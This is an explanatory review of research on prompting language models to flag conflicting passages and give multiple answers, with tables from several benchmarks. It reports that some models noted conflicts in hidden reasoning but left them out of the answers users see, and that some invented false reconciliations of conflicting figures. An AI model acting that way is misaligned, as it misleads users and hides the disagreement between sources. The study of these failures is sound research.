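# Prompting language models to flag conflicting passages and offer multiple viewpoints: what instructions achieve and where they fail

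## What conflicting passages are and what an instruction is meant to achieve

Conflicting passages are pieces of text that give incompatible answers to the same question. For example, a web search for the release date of season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* returned one page that put the premiere on 4 April 2017 and the final episode on 30 May, and another that gave 30 May as the release date. A language model that received both pages answered 4 April and left out the other date. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected this case for a test set in *DRAGged into Conflicts* and count 4 April as correct. Whoever wrote the second page had probably mistaken the last episode for the first. A model that picked the second page would have given the wrong date just as confidently, and neither answer would have shown the reader that the sources disagreed.

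Researchers have tried a simple remedy called a conflict-aware instruction, which is wording in the prompt that tells the model to look for conflicting information, report it, or at least allow for it. To test whether the instruction has any effect, they compare it with a plain prompt that contains the same question and passages but doesn't mention conflict.

### Where the two sides of a conflict sit

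A language model learns facts during training and stores them in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from these parameters alone. The context is the text the model receives along with the question: the user's own words, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents that a search has fetched. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents for a question and having the model answer from them. The search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude largely work this way.

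The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts conflicts by where the contradictory statements sit. In a context-memory conflict, a supplied passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, two or more supplied passages contradict each other, as the *Prison Break* pages do. In the third type, intra-memory conflict, a model answers the same question differently when the user rewords it. This involves no passages, so it has little bearing on how a model should treat its sources. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same scheme to agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), whose stored memories can contradict the written procedures they work from.

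Many of these conflicts arise because information goes out of date. A model's parameters don't change after training, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), another survey, names updated information as a common cause of conflicts between context and memory. Web pages also go out of date, so a search can return this year's count of something alongside one from three years ago. Xu and colleagues identify misinformation, some of it planted deliberately, as the other main cause. They also point out that RAG, which engineers use partly to keep answers current, makes context-memory conflicts inevitable, because retrieving a new document doesn't remove the old fact from the parameters.

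When two passages disagree, both statements are in the prompt and the model only has to compare them. A conflict between a passage and the model's parametric knowledge requires an extra step, because the model must first produce the second statement itself. The same passage can contradict one model's parametric knowledge and agree with another's, so an experimenter has to start by finding out what each model would answer without the passage.

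### Three aims, and who decides

In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model facing a conflict should detect it, pinpoint the conflicting information, and give a distinct answer based on each side.

For the *Prison Break* pages, detection means judging correctly that they disagree. Pinpointing means finding that they disagree about the release date, and judging whether this affects the question asked. The second page adds that the crew filmed mainly in Dallas, Panama City and Los Angeles, and someone who asked about locations could ignore the muddle over dates. Distinct answers would be 4 April according to one page and 30 May according to the other, each tied to its source. (Wang and colleagues worked with context-memory conflicts, so their pair consists of one answer from the passage and one from the model's memory.)

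A model can also do less and only tell the reader that the sources disagree. This is acknowledgement, which need not include the competing answers. A model can also give competing answers without acknowledging the conflict. For example, another response that Cattan and colleagues collected stated that the season premiered on 4 April and that it "was released on May 30", as if both were true.

Wang and colleagues justify their aims by appeal to the user's agency. They argue that which source deserves trust depends on the circumstances. A passage with newer facts should override the model's memory, but memory is the safer guide if someone may have tampered with the passage, and a matter of opinion may have no correct answer. Because a model often can't be sure which of these situations it is in, they would have it return the competing answers and let the user choose. Critics object that some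 conflicts have a right answer and should not be presented as a debate. Wang and colleagues also expect this approach to make models more resistant to malicious text, since no single source would settle the answer, and better at reflecting the range of opinion on social and political issues.

Earlier work mostly tested which source a model follows. When a passage contradicted a model's memory, which of the two the answer followed varied with factors such as the model's size and the passage's coherence. Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found models highly receptive to outside evidence that contradicted their memory, provided it was coherent and convincing. When the evidence was mixed, the same models strongly favoured the part that matched their memory. *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) found that models also tend to follow whatever appears most often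 in the passages. These experiments did not ask models to report disagreements, so they don't show whether a model that follows one source could also have described the other, as Wang and colleagues' proposal requires.

### How often sources disagree

The best-known estimate of how often search results conflict comes from Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*. To build the QACC data set, they took 1,510 questions labelled unambiguous in an earlier data set, fetched up to ten Google results for each, and paid crowd workers to look at the question with each result separately. About 25% of the questions counted as conflicting, meaning that different results led to different answers. Among questions beginning with "why" or "how", the share was close to 40%. Only one worker judged each question, but all workers had to pass an exam first,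 and the researchers' own labels for 20 questions agreed closely with the workers'.

The 25% figure is probably somewhat high as a count of true contradictions. The workers read search snippets, and Cattan and colleagues found that snippets can seem to conflict when the full pages do not. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, which the full articles tied to different events in the company's history. The apparent conflict remains for a model that receives only the snippets. However, QACC leaves out ambiguous questions, on which sources would probably disagree more.

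Finished answers also conflict. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 real search queries about pregnancy and baby care and compared Google's AI Overview, which a language model writes, with the Featured Snippet, which is text copied from a web page. When both appeared on the same results page, they were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time.

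The newest figure comes from *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, the search assistant of the Chinese company Tencent. All had already passed a check for correctness. In 32 of them (12.5%), the assistant had retrieved conflicting evidence and did not acknowledge it, a failure that scoring only the final answer would have missed. This is a minimum, because the scoring procedure stopped at each answer's first failure, and 112 answers failed on their citations before the check for conflict. The 32 are 22% of the 144 answers that reached that check.

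The same audit is relevant to the plan to let users choose. When QACC's annotators had to pick the correct answer from a conflicting set, they most often chose the one that most pages supported. They also relied on the source's reputation and their own common sense, and less on the publication date. Counting pages works only if the pages are independent, and 85 of the 256 Yuanbao answers rested on citations that traced back to the same origin. A reader or model that follows the majority would count that origin several times. Two dates alone would therefore give a user little basis for choosing, and the user also needs to see where each one came from.

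### Prompting styles and scores

Experimenters present instructions in several standard ways. Zero-shot prompting gives the model the task without examples. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Wang and colleagues' version also included solved examples with written-out reasoning, so any gain over zero-shot prompting combines the effects of the reasoning and the examples.

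Precision, recall and F1 are the usual scores for detection. Suppose that 100 sets of passages include 50 with a conflict, and that a model reports a conflict in 10 sets and is right about 9. Precision is the share of its reports that are right, 9 out of 10, or 0.90. Recall is the share of real conflicts that it found, 9 out of 50, or 0.18. F1 combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

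F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.90 × 0.18 / 1.08 = 0.30

The one wrong report is a false alarm, meaning the model reported a conflict where the sources agree. F1 can overstate how well a model performs when it raises many false alarms. A model that reported a conflict in all 100 sets, without distinguishing the sets that conflict from those that agree, would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

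Real results can be as lopsided as the invented ones. In Wang and colleagues' detection test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.144 with zero-shot prompting, for an F1 of 0.251. It almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed about six conflicts in seven. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.94 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer models explain only part of the difference, because the tasks differ. Gemini labelled each document separately as supporting a given claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, and a fixed rule then combined the labels. The text it was given contained everything it needed, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had to compare a passage with knowledge from its training.

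### Why wording might help, and why it might not

Models handle conflicting passages badly enough without a warning that a remedy is worth trying. In an experiment reported in *Who's Who* (2024), models received all the conflicting passages for a question but weren't told about the conflict. Their performance dropped significantly, although finding the answer in any single passage was easy. They generally did better when the passages contained many different answers than when they contained few, which suggests that a small disagreement is easier to miss than a large one. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) similarly concludes from Cattan and colleagues' work that models often fail to adapt their answers unless the prompt gives explicit guidance about conflict.

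An instruction is the easiest way to give a model such guidance because it doesn't require retraining. Liu, Ning and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned a small model on their annotators' explanations. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change the wording, try it on a few questions and remove it the same afternoon. They can also read the wording directly, which they can't do with a change to the model's parameters.

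An instruction adds no knowledge, though. If a passage gives a false date and the true one is neither in the other passages nor in the model's parameters, no wording will reveal the error. An instruction of a sentence or two also has to counteract tendencies from training, such as preferring evidence that matches what the model learned and siding with the majority.

Even when a model has the relevant knowledge, it may not produce it on request. Wang and colleagues took a correct passage about Pareto optimality, the economic state in which nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off, and replaced the term with "trade balance". They then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to write out its own knowledge and compare it with the passage. The model presented the passage's false definition as its own knowledge and found no inconsistency. Four of five further responses did the same. The fifth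 gave the correct definition, the difference between the value of a country's exports and its imports, and reported the conflict.

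## Tests with altered facts: noticing, locating and answering twice

The trade-balance passage that misled GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs to a set covering 9,083 subjects. Wang and colleagues built the set to test their three aims separately: detecting conflicts, pinpointing them and giving distinct answers. They presented the results at the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling. OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models, so the scores are out of date. The tests remain useful because they compare up to eight prompts on the same items, which shows how the choice of prompt affects the results.

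### Building a conflict with a model's memory

Wang and colleagues had a language model list 20 domains, such as computer science, then 10 fields in each domain and 50 entities in each field. An entity is any named subject, such as neural networks or Pareto optimality. After they removed duplicates, 9,083 entities remained. Because the model drew up the list, it probably had some information about every entity on it. They asked the model for "some context" on each entity in 50 words, without supplying any documents, and treated the reply as its parametric knowledge.

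Next they made an altered copy of each reply. If name-finding software identified people, organisations, places, dates or numbers in the reply, they picked one at random and replaced every occurrence with another of the same type from the same domain. This method, entity substitution, produced 3,080 altered passages. If the software found nothing suitable, they replaced the subject of the passage itself, a method they call entity shuffling, which produced 6,003. One example correctly describes acetamide as a white crystalline solid and the simplest amide derived from acetic acid. Shuffling replaces acetamide with acetone, which is a colourless liquid and not an amide.

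A swap doesn't always produce a contradiction. If one passage names someone as a chief scientist and the altered version names someone else, both may be true, because many organisations have a chief scientist. Five annotators therefore checked the method and found perfectly clear conflicts in 96% of the detection items and 83.5% of the pinpointing items. They agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). About one pinpointing item in six is doubtful, so even a perfect model could lose marks on those.

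### Detection

In the detection test, the model receives one passage, either its own text or the altered copy, and the question "Does the given context conflict with what you know?" It should answer yes to the altered copy and no to its own text. Given only the passage and question, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always answered no, which gave the F1 of 0.251 mentioned earlier.

Wang and colleagues then tried several general-purpose prompts, most of them with four solved examples. In their chain-of-thought examples, the model lists the facts in the passage, compares each with its own knowledge and counts the inconsistencies. Self-consistency extends this by having the model answer five times and taking the most common verdict. In generated knowledge prompting, the model first writes down what it knows about the entity, and this text is added to the prompt. In self-ask prompting, the model asks and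 answers follow-up questions before deciding. In break-down prompting, it gives a verdict on each sentence.

They also wrote an instruction specifically for conflicts, which has four steps:

1. Write down some knowledge about the main entity in the passage.
2. Go through the passage sentence by sentence and pick out the sentences that this knowledge can verify.
3. For each of these sentences, say whether it conflicts with the knowledge, and why.
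4. For the remaining sentences, say whether they conflict with anything else the model knows.

Checking every sentence is meant to catch details that the model can overlook when asked a general question about the whole passage. The model leaves vague sentences until the end. The method worked on the trade-balance passage, where the model wrote down the correct definition and then noticed that the passage gave a different one. Chain-of-thought prompting had failed on that passage, and voting didn't help because the four mistaken replies outvoted the correct one.

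The table gives the published precision, recall and F1 for all eight prompts. The last three columns convert them into counts, assuming the test contained 1,000 altered and 1,000 unaltered passages.

| Prompt (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Conflicts caught | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.999 | 0.144 | 0.251 | 144 | 0 | 57% |
| Few-shot | 0.999 | 0.351 | 0.520 | 351 | 0 | 68% |
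| Generated knowledge, with voting | 0.999 | 0.475 | 0.644 | 475 | 0 | 74% |
| Self-ask | 0.995 | 0.486 | 0.653 | 486 | 2 | 74% |
| Break-down | 0.863 | 0.693 | 0.768 | 693 | 110 | 79% |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.998 | 0.639 | 0.779 | 639 | 1 | 82% |
| Chain-of-thought, with voting | 0.998 | 0.644 | 0.783 | 644 | 1 | 82% |
| Tailored four-step instruction | 0.893 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 728 | 87 | 82% |

The tailored instruction has the highest F1, but its overall accuracy is about 82%, as is that of chain-of-thought prompting without voting. The tailored instruction catches 89 more conflicts but raises about 87 false alarms, compared with about one for chain-of-thought prompting. F1 doesn't reflect the similar accuracy because it doesn't count correct "no" answers. A model that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.67, higher than the scores for the few-shot, self-ask and generated knowledge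 prompts.

The assumption of equal numbers fits the design, in which each entity supplies one passage of each kind, but not most real uses. If only 100 of 1,000 passages contradicted the model and the error rates stayed the same, a model given the tailored instruction would catch about 73 of them and raise about 78 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. With chain-of-thought prompting, it would catch about 64 and raise one false alarm. An editor who checks every warning anyway might still prefer the tailored instruction, but someone using a chatbot would probably learn to ignore the warnings it produces.

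False alarms would probably be more common in practice too, because the model wrote the unaltered passages in this test itself, and a model is less likely to flag its own writing than almost any other text. The two prompts that work sentence by sentence are also the only ones with a precision below 0.99, perhaps because every extra sentence is another chance to raise a mistaken objection.

Some of the errors in the table may be formatting errors. Wang and colleagues counted a right answer as wrong if it didn't follow the format they had specified. A four-step prompt gives a model more opportunities to stray from that format than a yes-or-no question does.

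### Pinpointing

In the pinpointing test, the model receives a question with the passage and must say whether the passage conflicts with its own knowledge "regarding the answer to the question". An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote two questions for each altered passage. The first has the swapped-in entity as its only answer, and the second is unrelated to that entity. For the acetone passage, the first question asks for the chemical name of the simplest amide derived from acetic acid.

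The model should answer yes only when it receives the altered passage together with the question that the alteration affects, and no to the other three combinations. If all four occur equally often, a model that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.40, well below the 0.67 it would have on the detection test, so the scores of the two tests are not directly comparable. The items are also less clean, because every sentence in a shuffled passage is about the wrong subject, and it is hard to write a question that the conflict doesn't affect. This may be one reason why the annotators found fewer clear conflicts here.

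The tailored instruction for this test tells the model to disregard the passage and answer the question from its own beliefs. The model then looks for sentences in the passage that could answer the question. If it finds any, it extracts their answer and compares it with its own. If it finds none, it reports no conflict. This procedure reached an F1 of only 0.535, while self-ask prompting reached 0.621. Plain few-shot prompting scored 0.541, but with a very different balance of recall (0.860) and precision (0.395). If the four combinations were equally common, few-shot prompting led the model to report a conflict in about 54% of cases, when it should have done so in only 25%.

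Self-ask prompting resembles the tailored instruction. Its solved examples show a model answering the question from the passage, then from memory, and then checking whether the two answers contradict each other. It misses slightly fewer conflicts than the tailored instruction (a recall of 0.474 against 0.426), and the gap in precision is larger (0.898 against 0.718). The tailored instruction may be less precise because it requires an extracted answer. A model that answers a question in its own words and then copies a differently worded answer from the passage can mistake the difference in wording for a conflict. Wang and colleagues tried many versions and concluded that instructions may improve pinpointing only to a limited extent. Fine-tuning also helped less with pinpointing than with detection.

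A model can produce both answers and still miss the conflict, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did on the trade-balance passage. The question asked for the name of the economic state that the passage defines, which is really Pareto optimality or Pareto efficiency. With self-ask prompting, the model wrote that the answer was trade balance according to the passage and Pareto efficiency according to its own knowledge. It then generated a question about whether the two answers directly contradicted each other, answered no, and reported no conflict.

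Chain-of-thought prompting failed at an earlier step on the same question, because the model gave trade balance as its own answer too. The tailored instruction got both answers and the comparison right here, though it was not the best prompt across the whole test. An instruction that produces both answers doesn't guarantee that the model will compare them correctly.

### Distinct answers

The third test asks the model for both answers, without asking it to judge whether they conflict. The model receives an altered passage, a question about the altered part, and an instruction to answer "based on the given context and your own knowledge respectively". The answer from the passage is correct if it gives the swapped-in entity, and the answer from memory is correct if it matches what the model says when asked the question alone, whether or not that is true. Wang and colleagues removed questions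 where these two correct answers were the same.

The researchers' tailored instruction relies on explicit wording to keep the two sources separate. It first asks for an answer "solely based on the given context". It then tells the model to disregard the context, repeats the question in full, and asks for a second answer based solely on the model's own knowledge. The researchers repeated the question because models tend to lose track of information over long stretches of text. The table shows how often each answer was right and how often both were.

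| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo: memory | GPT-3.5 Turbo: passage | GPT-3.5 Turbo: both | GPT-4: memory | GPT-4: passage | GPT-4: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40.0% | 35.0% | 3.1% | 20.6% | 62.8% | 5.7% |
| Few-shot | 37.2% | 76.5% | 28.5% | 63.8% | 92.3% | 60.4% |
| Self-ask | 61.1% | 73.5% | 46.4% | 68.4% | 88.0% | 61.9% |
| Chain-of-thought | 57.5% | 78.2% | 47.3% | 69.1% | 87.7% | 62.5% |
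| Generated knowledge | 64.3% | 81.4% | 55.1% | 72.3% | 86.5% | 65.6% |
| Tailored instruction | 65.8% | 81.5% | 56.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

An instruction with no example had almost no effect, even with GPT-4. Both models usually gave a single answer. Asked about the economic state, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied only that it "is known as a trade balance". The wording may partly explain this, since a request to use the context and one's own knowledge could also mean combining them into one answer. Adding two solved examples in the few-shot prompt removed the ambiguity and raised GPT-4's score from 5.7% to 60.4%.

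The best of the more elaborate prompts doubled GPT-3.5 Turbo's few-shot score. For GPT-4, the elaborate prompts added only about five points. The words "solely" and "disregard" in the tailored instruction had less effect than one might expect. That instruction scored 1.8 points higher than generated knowledge prompting, which doesn't use them.

With the tailored instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly reported the passage's answer 81.5% of the time, but its own answer only 65.8% of the time. Its own answer was the one it had given when asked the question without a passage. In about a third of cases, then, the passage or the surrounding instructions changed what the model presented as its own knowledge, even though it had been told to disregard the passage.

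Part of that third may come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues assumed that the first answer a model gives to a question is its only answer from memory. To check this, they sampled more answers to 600 questions at a setting that makes replies more random. About 25% matched the original answer word for word, 65% were synonyms, and 10% were invalid or incorrect. They concluded that one answer per question is a fair simplification, and it is if synonyms count as the same answer. But any scoring that requires the same words would count it as a failure when a model answers "Pareto efficiency" once and "Pareto optimality" another time, even though the two terms mean the same thing.

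A useful assistant would have to do all three jobs in one reply. Wang and colleagues suggested combining the tests in this way but left the experiment to others.

### Which alterations are easier to notice

In all three tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better when shuffling had replaced the passage's main subject than when substitution had replaced a name or date inside it. This makes sense because a wrong subject makes almost every sentence wrong, whereas a wrong date may affect only one.

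Results also varied by subject. Models were best at detecting and pinpointing conflicts in history and health sciences, and best at giving distinct answers in biology. Art history and anthropology were among the hardest subjects. Wang and colleagues suspect that models do better in fields where their training data contained more disagreement, but they didn't test this. The mix of alterations doesn't explain the pattern. Models did well in history even though 449 of its 451 items use substitution, the harder kind. Most anthropology items (338 of 444) use the easier kind.

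They also tried two-hop questions, which require one answer in order to reach the next, such as the capital of the country where a celebrity was born. They took 400 such questions, replaced the model's answer to one of the steps with a different one, and added 400 unaltered cases. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached an F1 of 0.884, higher than in the main detection test. (A small test on value-laden situations gave a similar 0.87.)

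However, chain-of-thought prompting had higher precision than recall on the 50-word passages and lower precision than recall on the two-hop questions. On the passages, it missed more than a third of the conflicts and almost never raised a false alarm. On the two-hop questions, it caught 373 conflicts and missed 2, but raised 96 false alarms. The few-shot prompt had an accuracy of 48.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing at random. A developer who measures a prompt's false alarms on one kind of text therefore can't assume the same rate on another.

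### Two passages and a request for sources

In all of these tests, one side of the conflict comes from the model's memory. In *Adaptive Question Answering*, Shaier, Kobren and Ogren (2024) put both sides in the prompt, which is closer to what a search assistant faces. They labelled each passage (for example, "Document 1") and asked the model to cite the correct label with each answer. They tested five open models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), MPT-7B and Falcon-7B.

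The conflict-aware prompt states that the documents may conflict and includes one, three or five solved examples. In one test item, a passage about the first State of the Union address given in person names Woodrow Wilson, and its altered copy names Angela Hunte as the 28th president. Without the prompt, the largest Llama model answered "Wilson" and didn't mention the other document. With the three-example prompt, it gave both names and identified the document each came from.

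Across all the items with swapped names, the share of replies in which this model gave both answers rose from 16.4% to 88.3%. A single example was enough to reach 85.1%. Citation accuracy rose from zero to 86.7%, though the plain prompt hadn't asked for citations. With five examples, the scores fell to almost zero because the prompt exceeded the models' input limit and the question at the end was cut off.

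These are the largest gains from a conflict-aware prompt in any of the tests with altered facts, and they are due in good part to how the facts were altered. The two passages are identical except for the swapped name, so a model can find the conflict by spotting the one difference. Shaier and colleagues recognised this shortcut and had ChatGPT paraphrase the altered copies. The smallest Llama model then gave both answers 56.0% of the time, down from 76.4% when the wording was otherwise identical.

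The gain shrank further on ambiguous questions with unaltered passages. One is who voices Rocket Raccoon in *Guardians of the Galaxy*; one document points to Bradley Cooper and another to Trevor Devall. On these questions, the largest Llama model went from 4.3% to 35.4%, and its citations were right about half the time.

Results were even worse with more documents. In a multi-hop version, up to six relevant documents supported three different answers. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model found all three in 37.0% of cases with the conflict-aware prompt and 4.6% without it. When irrelevant documents were added, for a total of up to 14, it found all three in 2.6% of cases with the prompt and 3.5% without it. Search results contain plenty of irrelevant material, so this test is a better guide to practice than the one that produced the 88.3%.

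Reasoning alone does not explain the improvement in this experiment. Asking the largest Llama model to reason step by step, with no mention of conflict and no examples, left its score on the swapped names almost unchanged at 16.8%. Adding written-out reasoning to the conflict-aware examples lowered citation accuracy from 86.7% to 52.5%.

However, the conflict-aware wording was always paired with solved examples, so its separate effect is unknown. Zero-shot results from Wang and colleagues suggest the effect was small for models of that generation. When they asked GPT-4 in plain words for two answers, it gave both correctly 5.7% of the time.

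Shaier and colleagues also tested the models on passages that don't conflict. With the conflict-aware prompt, the largest Llama model's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 88.1%. MPT-7B's fell the most, from 81.2% to 73.9%, and Falcon-7B's improved slightly. Fine-tuning a model to give several answers reduced accuracy far more. The smallest Llama model fell from 84.8% to 64.3%, although fine-tuning had been the better method for multi-hop questions without irrelevant documents. The prompt may do more harm than these figures suggest, because a reply was scored as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, even alongside an invented second answer.

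### Newer models and more believable errors

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the three tests on models from 2025 or 2026. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) ran the closest equivalent of the distinct-answers test. To establish a model's prior answer, they asked it in several phrasings whether each candidate answer was correct, and kept only questions on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then gave the model a passage supporting the rejected answer, four options, and an instruction to combine its own knowledge with the passage and list every correct option. The model had to list both answers to get full marks.

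Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters almost never gave both answers. When the passage was plausible, between 0% and 2.1% of each model's replies were fully correct. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.5% on this measure but had an F1 of 61.5%. A reply that names only one of two correct options earns an F1 of 67%, so the model was probably naming one side and leaving out the other about nine times in ten. The instruction was weaker than the one from Wang and colleagues, since it asked the model to combine two sources and never said to answer from each separately. A vague request for both kinds of knowledge therefore rarely yields two answers, at least from models of this size.

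Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, on each half of the task. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own belief, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with that belief. The score fell to 33.7% if the passage made a plausible case for another answer, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With an implausible passage, it scored 71.8%.

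The opposite instruction, to rely only on the passage, also failed. An implausible contradiction lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 31 points. A model from the end of 2025 therefore still has difficulty keeping its own answer separate from the passage's, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and how believable the passage is makes a large difference.

Tests built on swapped words can't measure well how models handle real conflicts between passages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they edited single words and used randomly related replacements, and that real conflicts may be more complex. No chemist, for example, would defend a passage that calls acetone an amide. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to the method in general, because swapping an entity while leaving the surrounding text unchanged produces only shallow contradictions.

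Their own test mixes naturally occurring conflicts with evidence that GPT-5 wrote to fit the surrounding argument. When a question had one right answer, the strongest models found it in at most 68.0% of cases where the sources came from different times and 61.5% of cases where one source contained misinformation. The best score was 44.3% when the conflict lay in the reasoning. These figures measure whether a model picks the right side, and a model that fails to do so could still report the disagreement.

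Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, studied the reporting itself, using errors that take some expertise to spot. They started from university-level questions in health, psychology and economics that all five models in the study could answer. A language model then wrote a document arguing for a wrong answer. In one case, a young man has a stab wound to the chest, and the right treatment is to drain the fluid around his heart. The document recommends draining the space around the lungs instead. Swapping single words could not produce such a document, because it cites trauma guidelines and explains away the contrary signs by claiming that normal breath sounds may be deceptive and that a windpipe in its normal position shouldn't delay treatment.

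The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a multiple-choice test, each model had to justify its answer in two to four sentences, and no instruction mentioned conflict. In only about a third of the justifications did the model point out that the document contradicted its prior knowledge. GPT-5.4 did so most often, well ahead of the other four. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning, which many chat interfaces hide, than in the justification that users see. Part of the problem for these three models is that they left conflicts they had detected out of the answer.

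That third came from a plain prompt, and Luo and colleagues do not establish how much an instruction would raise it. The figure isn't comparable with GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall of 14.4%, because that model was asked directly about conflict and had much cruder errors to find.

The models also received realistic writing tasks, such as updating a hospital's emergency protocol from the supplied document. In these tasks, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

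## Real contradictions between two passages, graded by people

Some tests use contradictions from real texts. For example, scientific abstracts disagree about whether cats can pass the coronavirus to people, and Wikipedia articles give two birth dates for the same actor. These test sets are small because researchers have to check by hand that the passages conflict, but a model can't find the conflict just by spotting a swapped word. Luo and colleagues left open how much an instruction raises the share of conflicts that a model reports, and these tests answer that question for conflicts between passages.

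### One added sentence, tested on models of 2025

Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, tested eight models in May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They built their data set, NatConfQA, from two fact-checking collections, one on climate and one on COVID-19, in which some claims have evidence both for and against. Two annotators confirmed that the evidence conflicted, wrote questions that brought out the disagreement, listed the answers, and marked each pair of answers as conflicting or compatible. NatConfQA has 269 questions with a conflict, averaging 5.6 passages each. A third person checked a sample of 40 questions and confirmed 92% of the pairs marked as conflicting.

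The annotators marked pairs because one question can have both compatible and conflicting answers. Dogs, cats and ferrets can all test positive for the coronavirus, so a model should list them all. But if one passage puts the warming caused by greenhouse gases at 0.45 °C and another puts it at 0.8 °C, a model should give both figures and say that they conflict. Conflict recall is the share of the marked pairs that an answer presents as conflicting.

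The plain prompt asks for one sentence that includes every distinct answer. The conflict-aware prompt adds "If any answers conflict, clearly indicate which ones are in conflict" and an instruction to stay objective and neutral. Neither prompt contains solved examples, so the comparison isolates the effect of the added instructions, which Shaier and colleagues' experiment could not do.

| Model | Conflict recall, plain | Conflict recall, conflict-aware | Precision, plain | Precision, conflict-aware |
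|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% | 84.4% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8% | 79.7% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5% | 70.9% | 83.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.7% | 62.2% | 82.5% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.6% | 64.4% | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.3% | 59.3% | 85.3% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0% | 70.7% | 80.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 65.4% | 85.4% | 83.2% |

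All eight models reported more conflicts when the prompt included the added sentence. GPT-4o gained the most, and its result with the sentence almost matched o3's with the plain prompt. Precision fell for six models, by at most 6.8 points. Since every question in this comparison has a conflict, the precision figures don't show how often a model would raise a false alarm when its sources agree.

Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, graded the answers in the table. As a check, one person graded 120 answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By this person's count, each model reported 46.7% of the conflicts with the plain prompt. With the conflict-aware prompt, o3 reported about 73% and Gemini 80%. If the sample was split evenly across models and prompts, each figure rests on 30 answers, too few to rank the two models. The gain from the conflict-aware prompt was larger with the human grader than with o4-mini,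 so lenient grading by o4-mini can't explain it.

The added sentence raised average recall from 53.1% to 72.9% on questions whose answers all conflicted. On questions with both conflicting and compatible answers, recall rose only from 46.0% to 53.3%, a change small enough to be chance. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with altered facts, where prompts improved models' performance at detecting conflicts more than at locating them. An instruction makes a model more likely to report a disagreement, but the model may still have trouble identifying which statements disagree.

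Nachshoni and colleagues also had a person classify the mistakes in 160 answers to the plain prompt. Half of the answers contained a mistake. In 42% of the faulty answers, the model gave only one of the conflicting answers from the sources. For example, one model wrote that Antarctica was gaining 82 billion tonnes of ice a year, although the sources also reported a loss of 220 billion. In 17% of the faulty answers, the model blended the conflicting answers, turning the two warming figures into a range "between 0.45 to 0.8". In another 13%, it invented a way to reconcile them, such as a rise of 0.45 °C until 1945 and 0.8 °C afterwards. This last error is probably the most harmful, because it gives the reader a false claim and hides the disagreement between the sources.

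### Contradictions flagged by Wikipedia editors

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) is an older test that used weaker models, but people graded every answer in its main comparison. It also measured separately whether the models could find the contradictions.

When Wikipedia editors notice that an article contradicts itself or another article, they can attach a warning tag. Hou and colleagues at IBM examined 261 of these tags and judged 130 to be valid. They used the valid ones to write 253 test items, each with two short passages and a question that the passages answer differently. Both passages come from Wikipedia, so a model can't choose between them by trusting the more reputable publisher.

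In 161 items the contradiction is explicit. For example, one passage says that three monks know the secret recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and the other says two. The other 92 items (36%) have implicit contradictions, which a reader sees only after some reasoning. One of these concerns the sinking of the *Lusitania*. The first passage gives a number of survivors. The second says how many people were on board and how many died, so the reader has to subtract:

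1,959 on board − 1,195 deaths = 764 survivors

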